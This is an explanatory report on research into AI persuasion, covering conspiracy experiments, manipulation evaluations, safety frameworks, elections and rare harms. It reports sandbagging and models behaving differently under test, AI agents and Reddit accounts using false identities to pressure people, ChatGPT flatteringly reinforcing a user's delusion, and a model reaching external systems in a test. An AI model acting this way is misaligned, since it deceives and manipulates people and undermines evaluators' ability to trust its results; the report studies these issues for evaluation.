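| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
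| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

These figures compare people before and after the conversation, without a control group. Costello and colleagues omitted one because people who discussed an unrelated topic in earlier experiments hardly changed their beliefs. That is reasonable for changes this large, but it would be a poor way to detect a point or two of gain from learning.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it almost two-thirds less effective at promoting the theories, but left it about as effective at arguing against them. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, the model did not do so, and often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. These conversations lowered belief by an average of 14.4 points. The rest must then have raised it by nearly 8 points on average, so a little under half of the drop in effectiveness came from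 the conversations where the model didn't promote the theory, and the remainder came from weaker arguments.

Accuracy did not fully remove the effect, because a model can mislead with true statements. It can select suggestive facts, leave out context or place two facts side by side so that they seem connected. Even without the instruction, the most accurate quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations in favour of a theory raised belief by 11.5 points. Checking the claims one by one would reveal few problems in such a conversation, so an evaluator should also ask whether the conclusion follows from the facts and whether the model left out facts that would change it.

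Averages can also hide differences in how many people move a long way. In the first experiment, arguing for a theory and arguing against it had average effects of similar size, but 16% of the people who heard the case against moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case in favour. A tactic that strongly affects a few people and doesn't affect the rest might have a small average effect, so an evaluator looking for such a tactic should examine the whole spread of results.

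### Whether being swayed by many claims is a weakness

In the study of expert persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI conversations (R² = 0.89). The researchers measured claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 counts the same as going from 20 to 40. After they accounted for the number of claims, AI persuaders had no clear advantage over human ones. The correlation is strong evidence that more claims and more persuasion go together, but the groups also differed in other ways, and the researchers never set the number of claims directly.

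Whether this amounts to a weakness depends on why volume works. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

- Each claim adds a little to the case.
- A longer list is more likely to contain the one argument that matters to a particular listener.
- People treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong.

People who are moved by a long list of claims are responding to reasons if each claim adds to the case, or if the list happens to include what they care about. Responding to the length of the list itself is a weakness, which a persuader can exploit with padding.

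Some of the evidence points to a weakness in human judgement. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims did (R² = 0.75). Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants felt they had learned as much from the inaccurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied (correlation 0.05).

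This does not settle whether people's judgement is flawed, because someone who cannot check a claim during a conversation may be reasonable to give it some weight. If so, the flaw would be in the information they were given.

The conspiracy experiments suggest that the content of claims matters as well as their number. Conversations with standard GPT-4o contained an average of 12.6 substantive claims, and those with the version told to be accurate contained 12.0. Yet even when the accurate version argued for the theory, it had only 64% of the standard version's effect. The averages include conversations against the theories, however, so they do not show exactly how many claims supported each one.

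An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by assigning people at random to a short or long list of strong or weak arguments. If ten weak arguments persuade people much more than two weak ones, and about as much as ten strong ones, people are responding to the length of the list.

Even a clear result would not make this a discovery by AI, because psychologists have long distinguished between weighing arguments and relying on shortcuts. According to the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory from the 1980s that Hölbling and colleagues use to interpret their findings, people who lack the motivation or ability to examine a message rely more on cues such as the source's credibility or the number of arguments. If this is a weakness, AI systems exploit a known one faster than anyone could before, producing nearly 300 words per reply in under a second, whereas human debaters took about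 a minute and a half to write 54.

### Manipulative tactics and changed minds

In the Google DeepMind study introduced earlier, Akbulut and colleagues use "propensity" for the frequency of manipulative tactics and "efficacy" for the change in people's beliefs or behaviour. They ran nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health in each of three countries.

The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as steering people towards one of two investment funds. They also told it to use specific manipulative tactics in one condition, and not to deceive anyone or invent information in the other. The control group read one-sided cards. The table shows how many of the people who began on the opposite side crossed the midpoint of the scale.

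| Topic | One-sided cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The model did best in finance, where it also affected what people did with money. About 60% of the people who talked to it put some of a small bonus into the investment strategy they had chosen, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. In public policy, more people agreed to sign a petition, but donations did not rise significantly. In health, neither measure of behaviour changed significantly.

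The cards may explain part of the difference between topics. The health cards imitated reviews by ordinary users and were more persuasive than the cards on other topics, so the model had less room to improve on them. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, possibly because its safety training kept it close to its instructions. Test results from one field are therefore a poor guide to results in another.

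Results for participants in India also differed from those for participants in Britain and the United States on 22 of 24 comparisons. Participants in India were more willing to commit to action on health and policy, but their existing beliefs strengthened less often. The researchers combined all the conditions for these comparisons, including the people who only read cards, so the differences may reflect how people in each country answer such questions or respond to such offers. They do not by themselves show that the AI's influence was stronger in one country than in another.

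In the policy conversations, using manipulative tactics more often did not clearly make the model more effective. When the researchers asked for such tactics, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, compared with 8.8% when they did not ask. The two versions changed minds and behaviour about equally often.

One likely reason is that most of the persuasion came from the information and arguments the two versions had in common. Another is that the tactics may have cancelled each other out. Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds, while those in which it disparaged an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information were more likely to.

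These associations don't prove that any tactic helped or backfired, because the researchers did not assign the tactics one at a time. For example, a model may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped slightly. The researchers also did not correct for testing many associations at once.

The measurement of propensity was uncertain. A language model decided which replies contained a manipulative tactic. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult cases. Such errors make any real link between tactics and outcomes harder to detect. Simulated participants were no substitute for people, because the share of replies containing manipulative tactics was more than twice as high in conversations with them, at 64.5% with the instruction to manipulate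 and 22.3% without it.

Like the penalties for known tactics, the count covered only a fixed list of tactics. An evaluator looking for unknown ones should start with the conversations in which people changed their minds and the judge found no manipulation, although ordinary information probably explains most of those changes.

### What can distort the results

Participants in these studies are paid volunteers who have agreed to hold a conversation and give it their attention. Many participants in the study of expert persuaders took part several times. The AI also led in participants' first sessions, and its lead was significant in 45 of 49 subgroups, so repeated participation and the mix of volunteers probably do not explain the lead. But no subgroup contained people who would never sign up for such a study.

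Volunteers can also drop out. In two of the four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues lost fewer people from the AI and control groups than from the groups with human persuaders. If the people who left were those who disliked an argument, the remaining group would look easier to persuade. The researchers recalculated the results under the most unfavourable assumptions about who had left, and the AI was still more persuasive.

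Participants may give the answer they think the researchers want, but several findings count against this as the main explanation. Someone who was just being polite would be unlikely to remember their answer ten months later, and giving away part of a bonus costs participants money, even if only pennies.

The conspiracy study provides another check on whether participants reported new beliefs only to please. In one experiment, Costello and colleagues had participants write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they were to share it. Models that argued for a theory raised belief considerably but barely increased people's willingness to post in its favour, while models that argued against it changed both. If participants had only wanted to please, their beliefs and posts should both have shifted in each case. The posts were hypothetical, though, so the result concerns what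 people said they would share.

Participants may report a change of opinion just to be polite. In a test of whether a system learns, this matters less if it is equally common in every arm. It becomes a serious problem when the system learns from the answers, because a chatbot trained on self-reported opinions could learn to make people feel obliged to report a change. Its score would then rise while their beliefs stayed the same. Measuring opinions later, or in a way that requires participants to give something up, helps distinguish real changes from polite answers.

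A model's refusals can also distort the result. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to argue for a conspiracy theory, it complied in only 21.4% of conversations. It usually argued against the theory instead, which lowered belief by an average of 14 points. The model could therefore change minds, but it rarely attempted the assigned task. Evaluators have to report how often a model attempts the task, or its refusals will look like a lack of ability.

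A harder case is a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. It might avoid manipulation that it would use on ordinary customers, or perform below its real ability. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, among the capabilities the company is studying, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a level for stealth and situational awareness. A paid experiment with a fixed scale and an assigned topic is probably easy to recognise. An evaluator can compare the model's behaviour in the experiment with a sample of its ordinary conversations, and should treat a reassuring result with more caution if the two differ.

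Ethics limit what these studies can observe, since researchers may not cause real harm to find out whether a model can. Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds, supplements and charities, and explained the deception afterwards. Costello and colleagues had a second model correct the false claims, and people in the first experiment then believed the theory 5.8 points less than they had at the start. Because of these precautions, researchers learn how people choose when little is at stake. People might resist more when their savings are at risk, or they might be more vulnerable when frightened or desperate, and no ethical experiment can test this directly.

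### Who uses the measurements

Google DeepMind's safety framework sets Critical Capability Levels, which are thresholds of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions. In September 2025, the company added a level for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). It covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). A company representative told Axios that DeepMind had developed new evaluations, including some with human participants.

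Google DeepMind (2026) described the threshold as exploratory when it presented the study by Akbulut and colleagues in March 2026. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, still lists harmful manipulation as a misuse risk. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version an improvement but objects that it still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

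The definition covers how much influence a model has, but not how the model acquired it. The published evaluation did not test how a model acquires influence either, because Gemini 3 Pro followed fixed prompts and was not given the outcomes from earlier participants. A model could score well below the threshold at release and rise above it after months of feedback, even if every test was accurate.

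By contrast, OpenAI has dropped persuasion from the dangerous capabilities it tracks. Persuasion was one of four tracked categories in an early version of its Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only three and leaves it out. The company now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. These measures can restrict known uses of persuasion, but none of them tests whether a model learns new ways to influence people.

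*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review on LessWrong, objects to dropping persuasion and to the general policy of defending only against threats that someone can describe in detail. The review raises the second objection about AI systems that act or copy themselves without human control, but it applies especially to undiscovered weaknesses in human judgement, which nobody can describe yet. OpenAI's list may change again. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, after a model reached external systems during a cybersecurity test.

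Akbulut and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice define harmful manipulation mainly by its results. Article 5 of the Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". This standard applies equally whether a system recalled a technique from a textbook or discovered it by experimenting on its users. A regulator who wants to apply the ban before anyone is hurt has to infer likely harm from experiments that were not allowed to cause it. This is one reason Akbulut and colleagues also count manipulative tactics, which an evaluator can observe whatever the outcome.

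Developers publish many of their results in the system cards or model cards that accompany new models. The card for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, drew on the study by Akbulut and colleagues, which did not test learning from people. Readers can check whether a newer card has the same gap by looking for a test that gave the model feedback on outcomes and included a shuffled-feedback control. Results on how persuasive a model is, or how often it manipulates, do not show what it could learn from its users.

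## Comparing laboratory results with what happens outside

If an AI system had learned a powerful new tactic from its users, the effects should eventually be visible in what people believe or do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of AI persuasion after the American midterm elections of November 2026. He accepts that AI systems out-persuade experts in the laboratory, but concludes that this does not carry over to the real world. His claim covers only systems that communicate information and opinions directly, and not, for example, an AI that controls what a social media platform recommends.

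### The search in elections and on social media

Some of the evidence comes from political advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project estimated that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads for the midterms, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost.

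These ads are a poor test of the laboratory results. One uses AI-generated pictures of Democratic politicians in Greek armour, hiding inside a Trojan horse and plotting to take over Michigan, but viewers could not argue with the video or ask for evidence. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, notes that conversations in the levers study were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single, static messages. The estimate may also miss the most convincing ads. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) says that the researchers looked for news reports, disclaimers and visible signs of AI, and that the resulting list is an undercount.

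Tadepalli also compared the election results with the polls. If AI messages had changed many minds late in the campaign, the Republicans, who spent the most on them, should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This makes a large swing unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. If AI ads had gained the Republicans one point and the polls had missed five points of Democratic support for other reasons, the error would still have been four points.

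Foreign influence operations seem to have done no better. OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT described five, and none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many operations used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. However, the report dates from 2024 and covers only operations that OpenAI caught. Tadepalli's impression that fake social media accounts change nobody's mind has a similar limitation, since he can judge only the accounts he recognises as fake.

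His most direct evidence concerns chatbots that canvass voters by text message. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

Other writers put less weight on the missing effects. *AI and the Future of American Politics*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, warns that the most important uses of AI in the 2026 midterms may not come to light until 2027 or later. In 2016, Donald Trump's campaign appeared to be neglecting data, and the public learned only afterwards how much it had relied on digital advertising. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, trusts real-world effects more than experiments and rates current systems well below their laboratory results, but still places them somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional persuader.

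### When nobody is paid to keep talking

Election experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025 show how much persuasion depends on getting a reply. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. AFP reports that the models moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. About one in 25 people in the United States changed their voting intention, compared with about one in ten in Canada and Poland.

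The models mostly argued politely and offered evidence, and they were much less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use facts. Arguing from evidence is a documented strategy that also worked in the levers study, so the experiments give no sign of a new weakness. The models made some inaccurate claims, and those supporting right-leaning candidates made more of them.

The researchers recruited participants on gig-work platforms and told them they would be talking to an AI. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which might have made them more resistant. But they had agreed to the conversation, whereas a voter who receives an unexpected text can ignore it.

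The table applies the American result to a campaign that texts 100,000 voters, using the reply rates that Tadepalli reports. The calculation assumes that one in 25 people who take part in the conversation change their voting intention, as in the experiment.

| Who takes part in the conversation | Voters | Changed intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, as in the experiment | 100,000 | 4,000 |
| Only those who reply | 1,700 | 68 |
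| Only those who stay for an hour or more | 170 to 340 | 7 to 14 |

The true figure probably lies between the last two rows, because an hour is much longer than most experimental conversations but a single reply is much shorter. Even with no loss of persuasive ability, the campaign would achieve less than a fiftieth of the experimental effect. Some of the people who changed their voting intentions would also change back before polling day. The calculation supports Simon and Tadepalli's shared explanation that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening.

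Cost estimates that include reaching people also show a much smaller advantage for AI than the near-zero cost of generating text might suggest. Simon cites research by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, who estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving would still matter to a campaign manager.

Limited attention is less of an obstacle to learning. By Lehr's rule, detecting a 2-point difference between two tactics takes 3,200 conversations in total. At a reply rate of 1.7%, a campaign would need to text about 190,000 people to get that many, which is feasible for a large campaign. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that already record what each voter wants so that campaigns can use it in later messages, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that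 such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. Campaigns never see how anyone votes, but they do see who replies, so a system could learn how to get attention, much as Meta's AdLlama learned from clicks.

General-purpose chatbots don't have to compete for attention in the same way, because people come to them. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports that 8% of American adults said in October 2026 that they were using chatbots for information about the elections. Of those, 40% wanted suggestions about how to vote, or about 3% of all adults. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a voter who spent hours, unpaid, going through his ballot with ChatGPT, which told him that it should not try to manipulate his views.

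Rafael Batista, who worked on *Words that work*, told NPR that a chatbot may select material that strengthens a person's existing leanings. If so, it would push Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, and the two effects could cancel out in an election result. A comparison with the polls would then show no effect, even if many people had become more certain of their views.

### An undisclosed test on Reddit

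Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure AI persuasion without telling people that they were in an experiment. From late 2024 to early 2025, they ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that AI had written them.

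Some comments came from a model that was given only the post. For others, a second model first estimated the poster's age, sex, politics and other characteristics from earlier posts. A third group came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

According to an unpublished draft, the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. Linch reports that the accounts reached the 98th percentile of the forum's users, while GPT-4o's written arguments had reached only about the 78th in OpenAI's test with paid raters. If both figures are right, the artificial test understated what a model could do, but the two are hard to compare because OpenAI's raters judged the quality of arguments, while people on Reddit reported whether their own views had changed.

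The draft was never peer reviewed, and its comparison with people was loose, because ordinary commenters had no prize to win and may have written a quick reply between other tasks. The AI accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Their success therefore combines skill at arguing with the false authority of personal experience. The test also does not answer Tadepalli, because people on this forum had asked for arguments against their views.

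The experiment provides little evidence that the models discovered weaknesses in human judgement. The model trained on successful comments earned deltas about half as often as the other two, so imitating past successes did not help. People have also used false identities and personal stories to persuade others for centuries.

The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and complained to the university. The researchers had not obtained consent, had broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments, and had shown people invented accounts of trauma on subjects that some may have found painful. Reddit threatened legal action. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. The researchers replied that they had read each comment before posting it and that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic.

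Linch considers the experiment unethical but more informative for that reason, since someone using AI to manipulate people would not follow ethical rules either. Consent does change how people behave, but an evaluator can reduce this effect and still obtain consent. Volunteers could agree to receive some persuasive messages, from people or machines, at unannounced times over several months, and learn afterwards which messages were part of the study. They would receive each message while busy with something else and could ignore it.

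Tests can also involve outsiders unintentionally. In August 2026, it emerged that AI agents in a test had used false identities to press a real software maintainer to accept their code. Maintainers decide which changes enter a shared program, and this one refused. Pressure and impersonation are known tactics, so the incident didn't reveal a new weakness in human judgement, and a single refusal can't show how often such pressure would succeed. But the maintainer had not agreed to take part, and evaluators who let agents contact the outside world have to prevent them from involving people without their consent.

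### The case for undiscovered weaknesses

People may have undiscovered weaknesses, some of them too complicated for human persuaders to exploit. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* compares strategies for exploiting them to a complex engine, which works only after someone has refined the design. Human persuaders rarely have enough time or data to refine such strategies, but an AI system could learn from millions of conversations with similar people.

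Whether millions are enough depends on whether a partly correct strategy has any effect. Suppose a strategy consists of ten choices with two options each, and only one of the 1,024 combinations works. Testing every combination on 256 people, the number Lehr's rule gives for a 5-point difference, would take about 260,000 people before any correction for multiple comparisons. With 20 choices, it would take about 270 million. But if each correct choice adds a little by itself, a system can test the choices separately and needs far fewer people. Large amounts of data therefore make a search possible only for strategies that are fairly simple or improve step by step.

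Experiments with images altered to mislead artificial neural networks provide direct evidence that searching for a machine's weaknesses can reveal something unexpected about people. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of these slightly altered photographs and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose the image altered to make a network classify it as a cat more often than chance, though neither looked like a cat.

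A machine can therefore find an influence on human judgement that its subjects do not notice and that no psychologist would have thought to test. But the effect was weak, and it appeared when people had to choose between two images with little else to guide them. Someone deciding how to vote has memories, friends and reasons to draw on. No one has shown that tiny changes in wording can add up to change such a decision.

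Our ancestors never faced a persuader on this scale, so some weaknesses may have survived natural selection. This doesn't show that any did, or that such a persuader could exploit them through conversation.

### The case against them

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than they seem. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent or has a reason to mislead them. When they are unsure, they usually keep their existing opinion. Mercier points out that propaganda and advertising mostly fail, or succeed by telling people what they already think.

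Given his evidence, a short message is unlikely to make most people believe something against their interests. The software maintainer's refusal is a small example of the vigilance he describes. But people need information to be vigilant, and a chatbot gives them little information about its motives. In the study of expert persuaders, participants could hardly tell which partners had made false claims. Vigilant people also accept good arguments, so a system that can produce plausible ones on any subject may persuade them without exploiting a hidden weakness.

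The political scientist Alexander Coppock finds in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that persuasive information usually shifts the views of people from different parties and backgrounds slightly, in the same direction and by similar amounts. An earlier study by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. The average effects were small and varied little with the audience, the sender or the type of message.

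The results of these experiments are evidence against strong hidden weaknesses that follow party or similar lines, because such weaknesses should have produced larger effects in some groups. This agrees with the small gains from personalisation in the levers study. However, people wrote Coppock's messages, and nobody selected them by searching through thousands of variants. His groups were also broad, and two groups with the same average can each contain a few people who react strongly. Similar reactions across groups could even help an influencer, because a tactic discovered on one group would probably work on others.

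Rival persuaders limit influence too. If both candidates use equally persuasive chatbots on the same voters, much of the effect cancels out, and once one side's tactic becomes public, the other can copy it or warn people. This competition protects elections better than it protects individuals. A person who confides in one chatbot every night may not hear from a rival, and a tactic that nobody has identified is hard to copy or warn about. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that a future system could also influence the people around its target and much of the information the target sees. That would weaken the protection further, but the paper is describing systems with far more control over people's surroundings than a chatbot has.

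### How a small average can hide severe effects

Most of the evidence against strong influence consists of averages, which reveal little about rare harm. Suppose a chatbot changes the beliefs of one user in 1,000 by 60 points and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is 0.06 points. If the standard deviation is 20 points, a trial would need about 1.8 million people per arm to detect that effect, according to Lehr's rule.

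Counting the severe cases takes far fewer people. If the chatbot raises them from 5 to 15 per 10,000 people, about 16,000 people per arm are enough. But the evaluator has to know what to count, and a typical study with 500 people per arm would have less than one extra case on average. Vulnerable people may also be less likely to volunteer, and researchers often have an ethical duty to exclude them.

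Companies' own data suggest that warning signs are about this rare. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users at the time, so these would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions in fewer than one in 1,000. Users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, so training on user ratings could make such conversations more common.

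The *New York Times* described one such case in August 2025. Over three weeks, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. Brooks asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and it kept reassuring him. He gave up the belief after consulting a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini. He was as vigilant as Mercier would expect, but for most of the three weeks he was checking ChatGPT's claims by asking ChatGPT.

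Researchers disagree about how often chatbots cause such episodes. A chatbot might start a delusion in a healthy person, strengthen one that was already developing, or merely record the thoughts of someone who would have become ill anyway. OpenAI's percentages can't distinguish these possibilities, because people with psychosis also use chatbots. Individual transcripts show what the chatbot encouraged, but not what would have happened without it.

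The same problem affects research on dependence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how much time to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it.

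Developers are best placed to settle the matter. When they release an update to a random share of users, they could compare how often signs of delusion, dependence or crisis appear among users of the old and new versions. A difference would show that the update had changed the number of cases, as long as the developer checked that it had not merely made people more willing to talk about their problems.
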